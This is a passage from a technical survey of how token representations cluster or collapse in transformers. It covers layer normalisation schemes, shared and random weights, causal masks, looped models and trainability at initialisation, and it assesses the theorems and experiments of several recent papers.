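| 10 | (−0.500, −0.866) | (−0.001, 0.983) |

With LN, the second token settles 150° away from the first. Without it, the two merge.

At $(-0.5,-0.866)$ the term $2a$ equals −1 and cancels the pull of the first token. Averaging then only halves the second token's length, and LN restores it, so the same cancellation happens in the next layer. LN thus preserves the repulsion that the value matrix supplies. Without LN, the halving shrinks $a$ toward zero at every layer while the pull stays at 1, so the pull soon outweighs $2a$.

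This happens from a wide range of starting points. If the first token is already at $(0,1)$, the second ends at $(-0.5,-0.866)$ when it starts anywhere on the 150-degree arc from $(-0.5, 0.866)$ through $(-1,0)$ to $(0,-1)$, excluding the endpoints. From the rest of the circle, the second token joins the first, so whether these weights cause collapse depends on the input.

Wu and colleagues extend the example to any number of tokens and dimensions. With a causal mask and suitable weights, a single network has at least $2^k$ stationary arrangements of rank $k$, for every $k$ from 1 to the smaller of $n$ and $d$. They also prove that a positive-volume set of starting positions doesn't converge to rank one. The proof takes the tokens in order and assumes the earlier ones have already reached their limits. It doesn't show which arrangement the tokens approach. In simulations, only starting points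 in fairly small regions converged to the full-rank arrangements.

A full-rank arrangement may also be nearly one-dimensional. The construction requires $w$ to be at least $n$ for arrangements of every rank to coexist. For 100 tokens and $w = 100$, the paper's bound puts the stable rank of the full-rank arrangement (computed here without subtracting the mean token) at no more than 1.0001. The tokens then lie almost exactly at opposite ends of one line through the origin. They are far apart, but a measure that counts directions would show near-total collapse.

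The construction relies on the causal mask, because later tokens must not disturb earlier ones. Wu and colleagues leave open whether similar arrangements exist when attention runs in both directions, but they suspect not. Two tokens can at least avoid merging under full attention. An example is $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ with identity queries and keys, $\beta = 1$, and a value matrix that keeps the direction $(1,-1)$ and shrinks $(1,1)$ to 46 percent. Attention shrinks the difference between the tokens by the same factor, so LN returns them to where they started. This balance is unstable, since a pair placed symmetrically about the direction $(1,1)$ merges if it starts 80° apart and moves to opposite poles if it starts 100° apart. The opposite poles are a stable arrangement, but they have rank one. So with LN, full attention can keep tokens apart, but this example doesn't show whether it can also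 hold them stably at full rank.

### The comparison on BERT

Wu and colleagues tested the effect of LN on BERT with 3,000 128-token Wikipedia excerpts. After each layer, they measured $\mu$, the square root of the sum of the tokens' squared distances from their mean. They compared attention alone, attention with LN, attention with skip connections, attention with both, and the full transformer, each under four attention masks.

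| Variant | Random weights | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attention alone | $\mu$ falls exponentially to zero | $\mu$ falls exponentially to zero |
| Attention with LN | $\mu$ levels off well above zero | LN helps only in combination with other parts |
| Full transformer | $\mu$ stays fairly stable | $\mu$ stays fairly stable |

In a randomly initialised BERT with 128 layers, adding LN to attention was again enough to stop $\mu$ from falling. Skip connections without LN made $\mu$ unstable, especially in deep layers.

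These results refute the claim that LN makes no difference, but $\mu$ is an absolute distance, and LN changes the size of the tokens as well as their directions. With independent random weights of standard deviation 0.02, BERT's value and output matrices together shrink a typical vector to about 31 percent of its length. Over 12 layers, that alone would cut $\mu$ by a factor of more than a million, even if the angles between tokens never changed. LN removes this shrinkage and, when the learned scale is 1, keeps each token at a length of about 28, the square root of 768. For 128 tokens of that length, $\mu$ would still be 31 if every pair had a cosine of 0.99. So $\mu$ can be well above zero even when the tokens point in almost the same direction. Dividing $\mu$ by the overall size of the token matrix, as Dong and colleagues did in their test, would have separated changes in size from changes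 in direction.

The trained weights had adapted to the full architecture, as in Dong and colleagues' test without skip connections, so the failure of LN alone in this test is weak evidence about a model trained with only attention and LN.

### Is normalisation neutral to rank?

Cirrincione takes a third position in an April 2026 preprint, arguing that LN neither causes nor mitigates collapse because it preserves the rank of the token matrix at every layer. The premise about rank is largely right, but it doesn't follow that LN has no effect on collapse.

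Rescaling the rows of a matrix by nonzero factors preserves its rank. Subtracting each token's mean also preserves it, unless some weighted sum of the tokens equals a vector with identical nonzero entries. At least $d$ tokens in general position span the whole space, so subtracting their means lowers the rank by one. For example, layer normalisation turns the tokens $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ into $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$, which reduces the rank from 2 to 1. Cirrincione treats sequences longer than $d$ as the common case, and for such sequences mean subtraction usually lowers the rank.

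Exact rank is a poor test of collapse here too. In the example with $w = 2$, the two-token matrix has rank 2 at every finite layer, with or without LN, but its limit has rank 2 with LN and rank 1 without it. Preserving rank layer by layer is therefore consistent with the theorem of Wu and colleagues. They prove that for some weights and inputs there is no collapse to rank one, although Cirrincione describes their result as one about the rate of collapse.

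The preprint also makes a stronger claim, stated as a theorem, that LN leaves affine rank unchanged under four conditions. Affine rank is the dimension of the smallest flat set (a line, a plane and so on) that contains all the tokens. But scaling points to unit length can change their affine rank. For example, the points $(1,0)$, $(1,1)$ and $(1,2)$ lie on a line, so their affine rank is 1. Scaled to unit length, they become $(1,0)$, $(0.71,0.71)$ and $(0.45,0.89)$, which lie on a circle. No line passes through all three, so their affine rank is 2.

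That example uses RMSNorm, but the same happens with full LN. The points $(1,-1,0)$, $(2,0,-2)$ and $(3,1,-4)$ also lie on a line, already have mean zero and satisfy all four conditions. After LN they no longer lie on a line. The proof covers only the possibility that rescaling lowers the affine rank, when rescaling can also raise it. The claim about affine rank is therefore false as stated, though the claim about matrix rank holds under its conditions.

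### One motion, several speeds

Wu and colleagues study networks without skip connections, where the position of LN hardly matters. Normalisation and attention alternate either way, so Post-LN and Pre-LN produce the same sequence of directions. With skip connections the two differ, because Pre-LN lets the running sum grow.

Karagodin, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Normalization in Attention Dynamics*, compare six schemes in the mean-field setting, with continuous depth, identity matrices and no MLP. They write each token as a length times a direction, $x_j = r_j\theta_j$. If the token moves with velocity $\dot x_j$, its direction changes at the rate

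$$\dot\theta_j = \frac{1}{r_j}\,P_{\theta_j}\dot x_j ,$$

where $P_{\theta_j}$ removes the part along $\theta_j$. A given push turns a long token less than a short one. Under Pre-LN, $\dot x_j$ is the attention output $u_j$, computed from the normalised tokens, so the direction follows the Post-LN equation with its speed divided by $r_j$. The other schemes fit the same pattern,

$$\dot\theta_j = \frac{1}{s_j}\,P_{\theta_j}u_j ,$$

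and differ only in the speed factor $s_j$.

Four of the schemes are newer than Post-LN and Pre-LN. Peri-LN normalises both the input and the output of each sublayer. Mix-LN uses Post-LN in early layers and Pre-LN in later ones. The nGPT architecture normalises the attention output, multiplies it by a learned step size $\alpha$, adds it to the token and normalises the sum. Square-root scaling, in the version Karagodin and colleagues analyse, is Post-LN with the update at depth $t$ divided by $\sqrt{t+1}$. The last column of the table gives the rate at which the cosine shared by all pairs of tokens approaches 1 at large $t$, when all pairs start at right angles and have equal lengths.

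| Scheme | Speed factor $s_j$ | Gap to full alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Post-LN | $1$ | $e^{-2t}$ |
| Pre-LN | $r_j$ | $1/t^2$ |
| Peri-LN | $r_j\lVert u_j\rVert$ | $1/t^2$ |
| Mix-LN | $1$, later $r_j$ | $1/t^2$ |
| nGPT, constant $\alpha$ | $\lVert u_j\rVert/\alpha$ | $e^{-2\alpha t}$ |
| Square-root scaling | $\sqrt{t+1}$ | $e^{-4\sqrt t}$ |

The paper's discussion section lists nGPT with constant $\alpha$ once among the schemes that slow down polynomially, but the paper's formula gives the exponential rate shown here.

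The rate for Pre-LN comes from the growth of the tokens. Once they nearly agree, the attention output has length close to 1 and points along each token, so the token length $r$ grows by about 1 per unit of time and soon $r \approx t$. The gap $g$ then obeys $\dot g = -2g/t$ instead of the Post-LN equation $\dot g = -2g$, so it shrinks like $1/t^2$. Late in clustering, Pre-LN at time $t$ has therefore progressed about as far as Post-LN does in $\ln t$ units of time. For example, Pre-LN at time 100 is about where Post-LN is after $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$ units.

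One can solve the equations exactly when $\beta = 0$, so that every token attends equally to all. For 100 tokens of length 1 that start at right angles, they take these times to reach a given cosine:

| Cosine | Post-LN | Pre-LN | Peri-LN | nGPT, $\alpha = 1$ | Square-root scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 3.6 |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 11.9 | 9.9 | 2.9 | 9.9 |
| 0.9999 | 6.9 | 102 | 99.9 | 5.2 | 18.8 |

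Post-LN and Pre-LN cluster tokens at almost the same speed at first, and their speeds diverge only once the tokens have begun to align. Peri-LN and nGPT start much faster because they scale the average of 100 orthogonal unit vectors, which has a length of only 0.1, up to length 1. Karagodin and colleagues prove that these two schemes have a similar early advantage when the tokens point in random directions, $\beta = 1$, and the query, key and value matrices have bounded size.

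In this example, the tokens under Pre-LN collapse in angle but not in distance. Equal attention adds the same vector to all of them, so the distance between any two stays at 1.41. Their common part grows until the differences are small by comparison. When the cosine reaches 0.99, each token has length 10.

### Same destination, different routes

Schemes with different speed factors can also move tokens along different paths. Square-root scaling follows exactly the same path as Post-LN because it slows all tokens equally. Under Pre-LN, each token has its own length and long tokens move more slowly than short ones, so groups may form or merge in a different order. Karagodin and colleagues point this out, but their theory doesn't compare the schemes between the first layers and the final approach.

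Tokens nearly always end up in a single cluster, whichever normalisation scheme is used. With identity matrices, the single-cluster theorem for Post-LN extends to nGPT and square-root scaling. For the schemes in which tokens grow, the theorem allows an exception in which some token's growth rate keeps returning to values near zero. This exception cannot occur for Pre-LN and Peri-LN when $n < e^\beta$, which permits up to 148 tokens at $\beta = 5$ and about 22,000 at $\beta = 10$. So Pre-LN delays the single cluster but does not prevent it. Preventing it requires changing the value matrices, as in the counterexample of Wu and colleagues.

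The late rates also hold without perfect symmetry, but only for tokens that have almost merged. The theorem requires the cosine between every pair of tokens to exceed $1 - 1/(100n^2\beta^2)$. With 100 tokens and $\beta = 5$, the tokens must all lie within about 0.02° of one another. However, the theorem allows any queries and keys whose combined matrix has norm at most 1.

Karagodin and colleagues conclude that Pre-LN makes better use of depth than Post-LN because its tokens keep moving for longer, and they single out Peri-LN as the scheme that moves tokens well in both early and late layers. They trained no models, so their preference for Peri-LN rests on how tokens move and not on measured performance. Dividing by $r_j$ slows convergence and so helps Pre-LN resist collapse, but it may also leave the late layers doing very little. A token of length 50 that receives an update of length 1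 turns by at most 1.1°. Karagodin and colleagues also cite work in which people removed deep layers from large language models with little loss.

### Random weights and the missing MLP

With identity matrices, every update pushes tokens in a similar direction, so their lengths grow in proportion to $t$. In randomly initialised transformers, updates point in unrelated directions and lengths grow only like $\sqrt t$. Karagodin and colleagues list this discrepancy among their limitations. Substituting $r = \sqrt t$ into the equation for the gap, with nothing else changed, would make Pre-LN cluster like $e^{-4\sqrt t}$. But random value matrices would also weaken the attraction between tokens, so neither formula should be treated as a prediction for a real network.

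To check the qualitative results, they simulated attention layers with random weights, using 128 tokens and 100,000 runs per setting. With 512 dimensions and one head, the average cosine between tokens rose faster at first under Peri-LN and nGPT. Later, tokens moved together faster under Post-LN and nGPT than under Pre-LN and Peri-LN. This order matches the table for $\beta = 0$, although the simulations did not use identity matrices. In other runs, they varied the dimension and the temperature, drew new weights at every layer, or copied the shape of a small GPT-2 with 12 heads.

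These simulations seem to conflict with Wu and colleagues' result for a random BERT, in which LN kept $\mu$ from falling to zero over 128 layers. Part of the conflict may come from the measures, since $\mu$ can be large even when cosine similarity is high. The networks also differ, because the BERT variant with LN alone had no skip connections.

None of the simulations includes an MLP. Adding one would not remove the division by $r_j$, because the formula for $\dot\theta_j$ is only a change to polar coordinates and holds for any update. In a full Pre-LN block, an MLP update of a given size therefore turns a token less when the token's norm is larger, as an attention update does. However, the tokens may no longer converge to one direction, because an MLP can push them apart.

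## Shared weights, identity matrices and attention masks

The clustering theorems of the mean-field model assume that every layer has the same weights, that the query, key and value matrices are the identity, and that every token attends to every other. The main model in Rigollet's survey makes all three assumptions. GPT-style language models satisfy none of them, since they learn separate weights for each layer and use a causal mask to hide later tokens. When theorists relax these assumptions, tokens still tend to converge, but often to two opposite points instead of one, and the very long waiting times before convergence may disappear.

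### Fixed weights and the leading eigenvalue

In *The Emergence of Clusters in Self-Attention Dynamics*, Geshkovski and colleagues find where the rescaled tokens $z_i = e^{-tV}x_i$ of the unnormalised model end up for many value matrices besides the identity. They can do this because the weights are fixed, so the same direction grows fastest at every depth.

Suppose the eigenvalue of $V$ with the largest absolute value, $\lambda_1$, is positive and has a single eigenvector direction, $\varphi_1$. Suppose also that a query and a key along $\varphi_1$ have a positive dot product. The tokens' components along $\varphi_1$ come to dominate the attention scores, which grow like $e^{2\lambda_1 t}$. Tokens with positive components soon attend only to the token with the largest component, and tokens with negative components attend only to the token with the most negative one. The rescaled components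 therefore settle at no more than three values. In simulations there are usually two, and the third, zero, appears only for special starting positions. If $V$ changed from layer to layer, the fastest-growing direction could change too, and the tokens with the largest and most negative components might not stay the same.

Other value matrices give limits of other shapes. The simple cases below use identity queries and keys.

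| Value matrix | Where the rescaled tokens end up | Simple case |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | On the boundary of a convex polytope, usually at its corners | In one dimension, at the two ends of an interval |
| One leading direction, positive eigenvalue | On at most three parallel hyperplanes | $V=\mathrm{diag}(1,0)$: first coordinates gather at up to three values, second coordinates never change |
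| Several leading directions with the same positive eigenvalue | On a polytope's boundary in those directions, anywhere in the others | $V=\mathrm{diag}(1,1,0)$: the first two coordinates gather on the edge of a polygon, the third never changes |
| Minus the identity | At the origin, even without rescaling | Tokens at $a$ and $-a$ obey $\dot a = -a\tanh(a^2)$ and shrink to zero |

Requiring the value matrix $V$ to have one positive leading direction is less restrictive than requiring it to be the identity, and some of the trained value matrices in ALBERT, a language model that shares its weights across layers, meet this condition. But only about 14 percent of random 128 by 128 Gaussian matrices do. For a general $V$, Geshkovski and colleagues conjecture that tokens cluster in as many directions as $V$ has eigenvalues with positive real part.

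### What symmetry adds

Identity matrices make the attraction between tokens symmetric, which is why the mean-field model has an energy that only increases. A weaker kind of symmetry gives a similar result for the distance between two tokens. Pham, Nguyen The and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamical Properties of Tokens in Self-Attention and Effects of Positional Encoding*, again leave out normalisation and fix the weights. Let $W$ be the merged query and key matrix, suppose $V$ is invertible, and let $A = W(V^\top)^{-1}$, where $A$ is no longer the attention matrix. Each token then moves according to

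$$A\,\dot x_i = \nabla f(x_i), \qquad f(u) = \log\sum_j e^{u^\top W x_j}.$$

The function $f$ is convex, so its gradient at two points differs in roughly the direction that separates them. If $A$ is symmetric, it follows that

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,(x_i-x_j)^\top A\,(x_i-x_j) = 2\,(x_i-x_j)^\top\big(\nabla f(x_i)-\nabla f(x_j)\big) \ge 0 .$$

When $V$ and $W$ are both the identity, $A$ is the identity too, and the ordinary distance between any two tokens never shrinks, although the angle between them can. When $V$ is minus the identity, the distance never grows.

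The proof uses every premise. If the weights changed with depth, the derivative would contain an extra term for the change in $A$. With a causal mask, each token would attend to a different set of tokens and so have its own function $f$, and convexity would no longer determine the sign.

Pham and colleagues also prove that all tokens shrink to zero when $A$ is negative definite and $W$ is positive definite. They trained one 24-layer language model with these constraints and another with the symmetric parts of both matrices positive definite. Without LN and MLPs, token norms shrank in the first model and grew in the second, as predicted. With LN and MLPs restored, tokens in the later layers of the second model still moved in groups. The prediction about norms transfers less easily, because LN resets the norm of each sublayer's input.

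Altafini (2026), in *Asymptotic Analysis of Discrete-Time Self-Attention Dynamics in Transformers*, keeps the skip connection, scales tokens to unit length and treats layers as separate steps. The weights are shared, but the queries and keys are arbitrary, and $V$ only has to be symmetric and invertible, with a positive largest eigenvalue that belongs to a single direction. If all tokens coincide at $x$, every attention pattern returns $x$, and the layer reduces to

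$$x \;\longmapsto\; \frac{x+\eta Vx}{\|x+\eta Vx\|},$$

where $\eta$ is a step size, equal to 1 in an ordinary network. Repeating this map turns $x$ towards the eigenvector for which $|1+\eta\lambda|$ is largest. With eigenvalues of 0.5 and −0.9 and $\eta = 1$, the factors are 1.5 and 0.1, so the eigenvector for 0.5 wins. Without the skip connection, the factors would be 0.5 and −0.9, and the other eigenvector would win. The skip connection thus helps to decide where the tokens gather, as well as how fast.

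Altafini proves that a single cluster at the eigenvector with the most positive eigenvalue is stable, though $\eta$ must stay within a limit if some negative eigenvalue is larger in magnitude. The result covers only tokens that start near that cluster. Arrangements with tokens at both ends of an eigenvector can also be stable, which never happens with identity matrices. With several heads, the sum of their merged value and output matrices replaces $V$ in the single-cluster result.

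### Weights that change with depth

Eigenvectors are of little use when they differ from layer to layer. Wu and colleagues avoid them in a theorem about attention without skip connections or LN. They assume that the query and key matrices have a common bound across all layers, and that the product of the value matrices stays bounded at any depth. Under full attention, every attention weight is then at least some fixed $\varepsilon > 0$ (unrelated to the constant in LN), and the tokens' distance from their mean after $t$ layers is at most a constant times $(1-\varepsilon)^t$.

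The theorem allows different weights in each layer because averaging with weights of at least $\varepsilon$ shrinks the spread of any set of vectors, regardless of the earlier averages. The tokens' common vector can still change from layer to layer. The condition on value matrices is restrictive, however. It excludes the earlier example where tokens starting at $a = 0.8$ moved apart, because the value matrix doubled one coordinate at every layer and the product of the value matrices grew without bound.

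This argument fails once the skip connection is restored, because a layer no longer replaces tokens with averages. In *Clustering in Deep Stochastic Transformers*, Fedorov, Sander and colleagues (2026) keep the skip connection, scale tokens to unit length and draw a new random value matrix for every layer. The queries and keys are fixed, there is no MLP, and the attention term is multiplied by $1/\sqrt L$ in a network of $L$ layers.

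As $L$ grows, the tokens' motion approaches a random process in which the same noise matrix acts on all of them. For two tokens with identity queries and keys, Fedorov and colleagues prove that they end up either at the same point or at opposite points. The second outcome has a positive probability exactly when

$$\cosh(2\beta) > d-2 .$$

This requires $\beta$ above 2.41 in 64 dimensions and above 3.46 in 512 dimensions. With fixed identity matrices, two tokens converge to one point from almost every starting position, for any $\beta$.

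At large $\beta$, each token attends mostly to itself, so a layer adds a multiple of $Vx$ to the token $x$. The updates to $x$ and $-x$ are therefore opposite, so opposite tokens stay opposite, just as identical tokens stay identical. In both cases the matrix of tokens has rank one, so random weights change the form of the collapse but don't prevent it.

Fedorov and colleagues study two tokens in a variant that replaces the softmax denominator with $n$. The value matrix in each layer is a small multiple of the identity plus noise of size $\epsilon$, and the noise is itself a random multiple of the identity. The two tokens end at opposite points with probability 1 once $\epsilon^2$ exceeds $2e^{-\beta}$, so even a noise level of 0.12 is enough at $\beta = 5$.

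Their simulations also raise doubts about how general metastable clusters are. At large $\beta$, tokens converged much faster with random value matrices than with the identity, and no long-lived intermediate clusters appeared in the ranges tested. With identity values, a token that attends only to itself is not pushed sideways, which explains the waits of millions of time units in the mean-field model. A random value matrix keeps pushing such a token. Opposite pairs also persisted in simulations with more than two tokens, though there is no proof for that case.

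Fedorov and colleagues also trained 128 attention layers without MLPs on CIFAR-10 images. Validation accuracy was higher when the value matrices started as independent random matrices than when they started as the identity.

Two other recent papers randomise different parts of the transformer. *Homogenized Transformers* (2026) draws independent queries, keys and values for every layer and head, and finds that many such layers act like a common drift plus noise. *Stochastic Scaling Limits and Synchronization by Noise in Deep Transformer Models* (2026) keeps the attention weights fixed and draws new MLP weights in each layer. Weights in different layers are independent only at initialisation. Training can correlate them, so a trained network may fit neither the model with fixed weights nor the one with independent weights.

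### Which tokens can reach which

Wu and colleagues' theorem holds if each token attends to itself and one token can influence all the others, directly or through a chain of tokens over several layers. If the longest chain needed has $r$ steps, the bound becomes $(1-\varepsilon^r)^{t/r}$. A causal mask satisfies the condition with $r = 1$, since every token attends to the first. A mask that separates two documents in one sequence doesn't satisfy it, because no token can influence both documents. The tokens in each document then converge to a common vector, but the two vectors generally differ.

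Local attention makes the chains longer. Suppose there are 1,000 tokens and each attends equally to itself and the 100 before it. Information from the first token takes ten layers to reach the last, so the tokens can't merge as quickly as under full attention. But the bound greatly exaggerates the delay. With $\varepsilon = 1/101$ and $r = 10$, it guarantees only that the distance shrinks by one part in $10^{20}$ every ten layers. The average chain of attention from the last token moves back about 50 positions per layer and reaches the first token after about 25 layers. The tokens would be almost identical after a few dozen layers.

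With layer normalisation and value matrices that only rotate, Wu and colleagues need a stronger condition. Either every token must be able to influence every other, which a causal mask rules out, or no two tokens may start more than 90° apart. They found that tokens in BERT and ALBERT met the 90° limit just after the embedding layer.

*Clustering in Causal Attention Masking* (Karagodin, Polyanskiy and Rigollet, 2024) adds a causal mask to the mean-field model on the sphere, which has a skip connection. Each token is then influenced only by itself and earlier tokens, so the energy argument no longer works, but the tokens can be studied in order. The first token attends only to itself, and if $V$ is the identity it never moves. Karagodin and colleagues prove that all the other tokens then converge to it from almost every starting position, for any fixed queries and keys. Full attention with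 identity matrices also leads to one cluster, but its position depends on all the tokens.

A small example shows how much this relies on an identity value matrix. Put the first token at $(1,0)$, use identity queries and keys with $\beta = 1$, and let $V$ keep the first coordinate and halve the second. The second token joins the first only if it starts less than about 118° away. If it starts farther away, it moves to $(-1,0)$, because $V$ pulls each token towards the nearer end of $V$'s leading eigenvector, and at those angles this pull is stronger than the first token's. If $V$ is the identity, the second token joins the first from every starting point except the one directly opposite.

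Karagodin and colleagues conjecture that if the eigenvalues of $V$ are positive and distinct, every token ends at one of the two ends of the leading eigenvector, whatever the number of tokens, the queries and the keys. *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (Rodríguez Abella, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026) describes theorems that give a single cluster for symmetric value matrices. These theorems are compatible with the conjecture because they concern tokens that start in one hemisphere, which excludes the far side of the sphere.

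The same survey covers a symmetric $V$ that changes with depth. The tokens then follow the leading eigenvector as it moves and stay within a ball around it. The size of the ball depends on how fast the eigenvector moves. This description is useful for a network whose eigenvectors change slowly, but if neighbouring layers have unrelated eigenvectors, the ball may cover most of the sphere.

Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Clustering Regime of Token Dynamics in Causal Attention*, remove the hemisphere condition and prove part of the conjecture, also for weights that vary with depth. Their conditions are strict:

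- $V$ is symmetric, and its eigenvectors are the same at every depth.
- The merged query and key matrix doesn't mix the leading direction with the others, and has a special form in the remaining directions.
- All the weights approach fixed limits as depth grows, and the largest eigenvalue in the limit is positive.

The main theorem, as stated in the body of the paper, also assumes that all earlier tokens have already converged to the two ends. The next token then comes arbitrarily close to one of these ends again and again, except along one path. This is weaker than convergence, which would require the token to stay close. Nguyen and colleagues write that their assumptions cover the shared-weight setting and that they therefore prove the conjecture there. But the conjecture allows arbitrary queries and keys, while their second condition restricts them. They acknowledge that trained transformers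 are unlikely to satisfy the conditions exactly.

They also prove that the largest eigenvalue has to be positive. In the two-token example, let $V$ multiply the first coordinate by −1 and the second by −1.5, with $\beta = 3$. A second token that starts within about 81° of the first settles 53° away from it, at neither end of the leading eigenvector. Some heads in ALBERT have value matrices whose largest eigenvalue is negative, so this case occurs in practice.

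All these causal theorems leave out the MLP, and those with a general $V$ require it to be symmetric. Without symmetry, tokens can behave differently. In Wu and colleagues' example, two tokens settle 150° apart, although that network has no skip connection.

### Networks that really share weights

ALBERT is a version of BERT that uses the same weights in every layer. Geshkovski and colleagues cite its designers' report that an ALBERT model similar to BERT-large has 18 times fewer parameters and trains about 1.7 times faster. The Universal Transformer also applies one block repeatedly. Both networks keep skip connections, layer normalisation and a sublayer that acts on each token separately.

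Networks such as ALBERT use the same weights in every layer, so the assumption of fixed weights holds for them. Theorists still assume identity matrices, no MLP and unlimited depth, whereas ALBERT usually has only 12 or 24 layers. When Altafini ran ALBERT's learned attention weights without the MLPs and with tokens scaled to unit length, the tokens converged to the direction that the theory predicts. This tests the theory of attention on realistic weights, but it doesn't show how the complete ALBERT behaves.

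Feeding an ordinary model's final token vectors back into its first layer also turns it into a looped model. The weights then repeat with a fixed period, and each full pass through the network applies the same map. Rodríguez Abella and colleagues tested this on two trained language models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-Neo 2.7B, with 100 prompts of 200 random tokens. They measured one minus the average cosine between each token and the first. This measure fell to zero in the full models, with their skip connections, LN and MLPs in place, and also with random weights, including weights redrawn before each pass.

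They also ran reduced models, but the text describes these as lacking skip connections, while the captions describe them as lacking feed-forward layers. This inconsistency doesn't affect the results for the full models.

In an illustration with an ordinary English sentence, GPT-2 XL produced varied words after one pass through its 48 layers. After four passes, or 192 layers, it produced the word "The" at every position. This collapse may partly reflect unfamiliar inputs, because the first layer never received final-layer vectors in training. A model trained to run in a loop could behave differently.

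### What a looped transformer can compute

Every approximation theorem for looped transformers also holds for ordinary ones. The converse can be shown with a simple construction if the tokens may be wider. To imitate $L$ different layers, the construction gives each token $L+1$ slots of $d$ coordinates and puts the input in slot 1. In every pass, the repeated block applies each layer $k$ to slot $k$ simultaneously and overwrites slot $k+1$ with the result. After $L$ passes, the last slot holds the output of the original network. This takes more than $L$ times the width, and the block contains all the original weights, so looping doesn't reduce the number of parameters.

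Looping is more efficient when the layers follow a pattern. In Yun and colleagues' universal approximation proof, the attention layers that perform the selective shifts differ only in a threshold. If an extra coordinate of each token stores the current threshold and the block raises it by $\delta$ in each pass, one block repeated $\delta^{-d}$ times can replace the $\delta^{-d}$ separate layers.

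The look-up stage of the same proof has no such pattern, because each layer stores a different output. A block with $P$ $b$-bit parameters can define at most $2^{Pb}$ functions for a given number of passes. With 10 million 16-bit parameters, it can't represent every possible table larger than 160 million bits, however many passes it makes. One could store a larger table in the digits of a few weights and read some of the digits in each pass, but those weights would need more precision as the table grew.

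Extra passes therefore add computation but not storage. This also holds in Svete and colleagues' result, where the repeated passes add only depth and the working space comes from filler symbols.

The slot and threshold constructions both leave out layer normalisation. Padding can restore it on bounded inputs for any fixed number of passes, but the padding may have to grow if the number of passes grows with the input.

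## Whether simplified models train like full ones

The theorems so far concern networks with fixed weights, either random or chosen by hand. Training changes the weights, so a model that describes a fixed network well may still be wrong about how that network learns. Theory is most complete for networks before training, when the weights are random and one can analyse attention, MLPs, skip connections and layer normalisation (LN) together. This theory predicts fairly well which deep networks won't train at all. For training itself, the evidence is mostly that small models show the same symptoms as large ones.

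### How collapsed tokens stop attention from learning

If all tokens at some layer are identical, attention returns the same vector for each of them whatever its weights are, as in Luo and colleagues' impossibility proof. Changing the query and key matrices then doesn't change the output, so their gradients are zero. Noci, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Signal Propagation in Transformers*, assuming uniform attention. That assumption isn't needed when the tokens are identical, and the argument also holds with LN and skip connections, since the query and key matrices affect the loss only through attention's output.

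The uniform-attention assumption is useful when tokens are similar but not identical. For Gaussian tokens with a common correlation $\rho$, Noci and colleagues find that the gradient of attention's output with respect to the query matrix is proportional to $1-\rho$, while the gradient for the value matrix is proportional to $\sqrt{1+(n-1)\rho}$. With 128 tokens, raising $\rho$ from 0 to 0.9 cuts the query gradient to a tenth and makes the value gradient about 11 times larger. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) can't suit both matrices because it uses the same learning rate for each.

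To keep $\rho$ low, they multiply each sublayer's output by a factor $a$ before adding it to the skip path. Their model has no LN and its MLPs are linear. If the tokens start at right angles with equal lengths, their formulas give a correlation after $L$ layers of

$$\rho_L = \frac{g-1}{g-1+n}, \qquad g = (1+a^2)^L .$$

With $a = 1$, as in an ordinary transformer, $g$ doubles at every layer. For 100 tokens, the correlation is 0.39 after 6 layers, 0.98 after 12 and above 0.9999 after 24. Scaling with $a = 1/\sqrt L$ limits how much the part shared by all tokens can grow over the whole network, so $g$ never exceeds $e$ and the correlation stays below 0.017 at any depth.

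Noci and colleagues left out LN because Dong and colleagues had concluded, from a mistaken argument, that it doesn't prevent collapse. In simulations of up to 200 layers with the $1/\sqrt L$ scaling, neither Pre-LN nor Post-LN changed the correlations much. Without the scaling, Pre-LN appeared to slow their rise.

Noci and colleagues also used the theory to change training. They added an inverse temperature to the softmax and chose its value to make query and value gradients about equal at the start. They trained German-to-English translation models with SGD and scaled sublayers, without LN. Adding the temperature raised BLEU from 32.79 to 35.69, while a Post-LN model trained with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter, scored 35.39. This is good evidence that unequal gradients hindered SGD, though it comes from one task and a model with six encoder and six decoder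 layers.

### Two ways to fail before training starts

The assumption of uniform attention is inaccurate when the initial query and key weights are large. *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them*, by Giorlandino and Goldt, drops that assumption and analyses a model with softmax attention, skip connections, ReLU MLPs and layer normalisation without learned parameters. The theory becomes exact as width and sequence length go to infinity.

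They track two quantities across layers: $q$, the average squared entry of a token, and $p$, the average dot product of two different tokens divided by $d$. The ratio $\rho = p/q$ is the average cosine. They also calculate the inverse participation ratio, $Y = \sum_j A_{ij}^2$, which is $1/n$ when a token attends equally to all $n$ tokens and 1 when it attends to only one.

At initialisation the attention scores are random. Let their standard deviation be $b\sqrt{\log n}$ for tokens with $q = 1$, so that $b$ measures the size of the query and key weights. The behaviour of attention changes sharply at

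$$b_c = \sqrt{\frac{2}{q(q-p)}},$$

which is 1.41 for normalised tokens at right angles. Below this threshold, a great many tokens contribute to each softmax sum and $Y$ tends to zero. All tokens receive nearly the same average, which leads to rank collapse unless the skip connection is strong enough. Above the threshold, a few of the largest scores dominate the sum and $Y = 1 - b_c/b$. At $b = 1.8$ this is 0.21, as if each token attended to about five others however long the sequence is. The random initial weights determine which five. Giorlandino and Goldt call this entropy collapse, because the attention weights have low entropy, and a skip connection can't repair it.

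A theory that leaves out LN misses its effect on the threshold $b_c$. For a fixed cosine, $b_c$ is proportional to $1/q$, so if the tokens' squared length $q$ grew tenfold in a network without LN, the threshold would fall from 1.41 to 0.14. Such a network could drift into entropy collapse as depth increases.

Giorlandino and Goldt repeat the update for every layer to obtain a trainability diagram, which shows which initial settings should allow a network of a given depth to train. Its axes are $b$ and the factor $\lambda$ that multiplies the skip path around attention. Below the threshold, attention in a Post-LN block multiplies $\rho/(1-\rho)$ by $1 + v/\lambda^2$, where $v$ is $d$ times the variance of the value weights. The MLP then usually raises $\rho$ slightly further.

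They tested the diagram on BERT-style models trained for one pass over TinyStories, a collection of simple stories. The table covers the 60-layer models, which had $b \approx 0.02$ and $v = 0.2$. Its middle column comes from iterating the published update with these values, starting from token vectors at right angles to each other.

| Skip strength $\lambda$ | Predicted cosine after 60 layers | Did the model train? |
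|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9995 | No |
| 1.5 | 0.93 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.73 | Yes |

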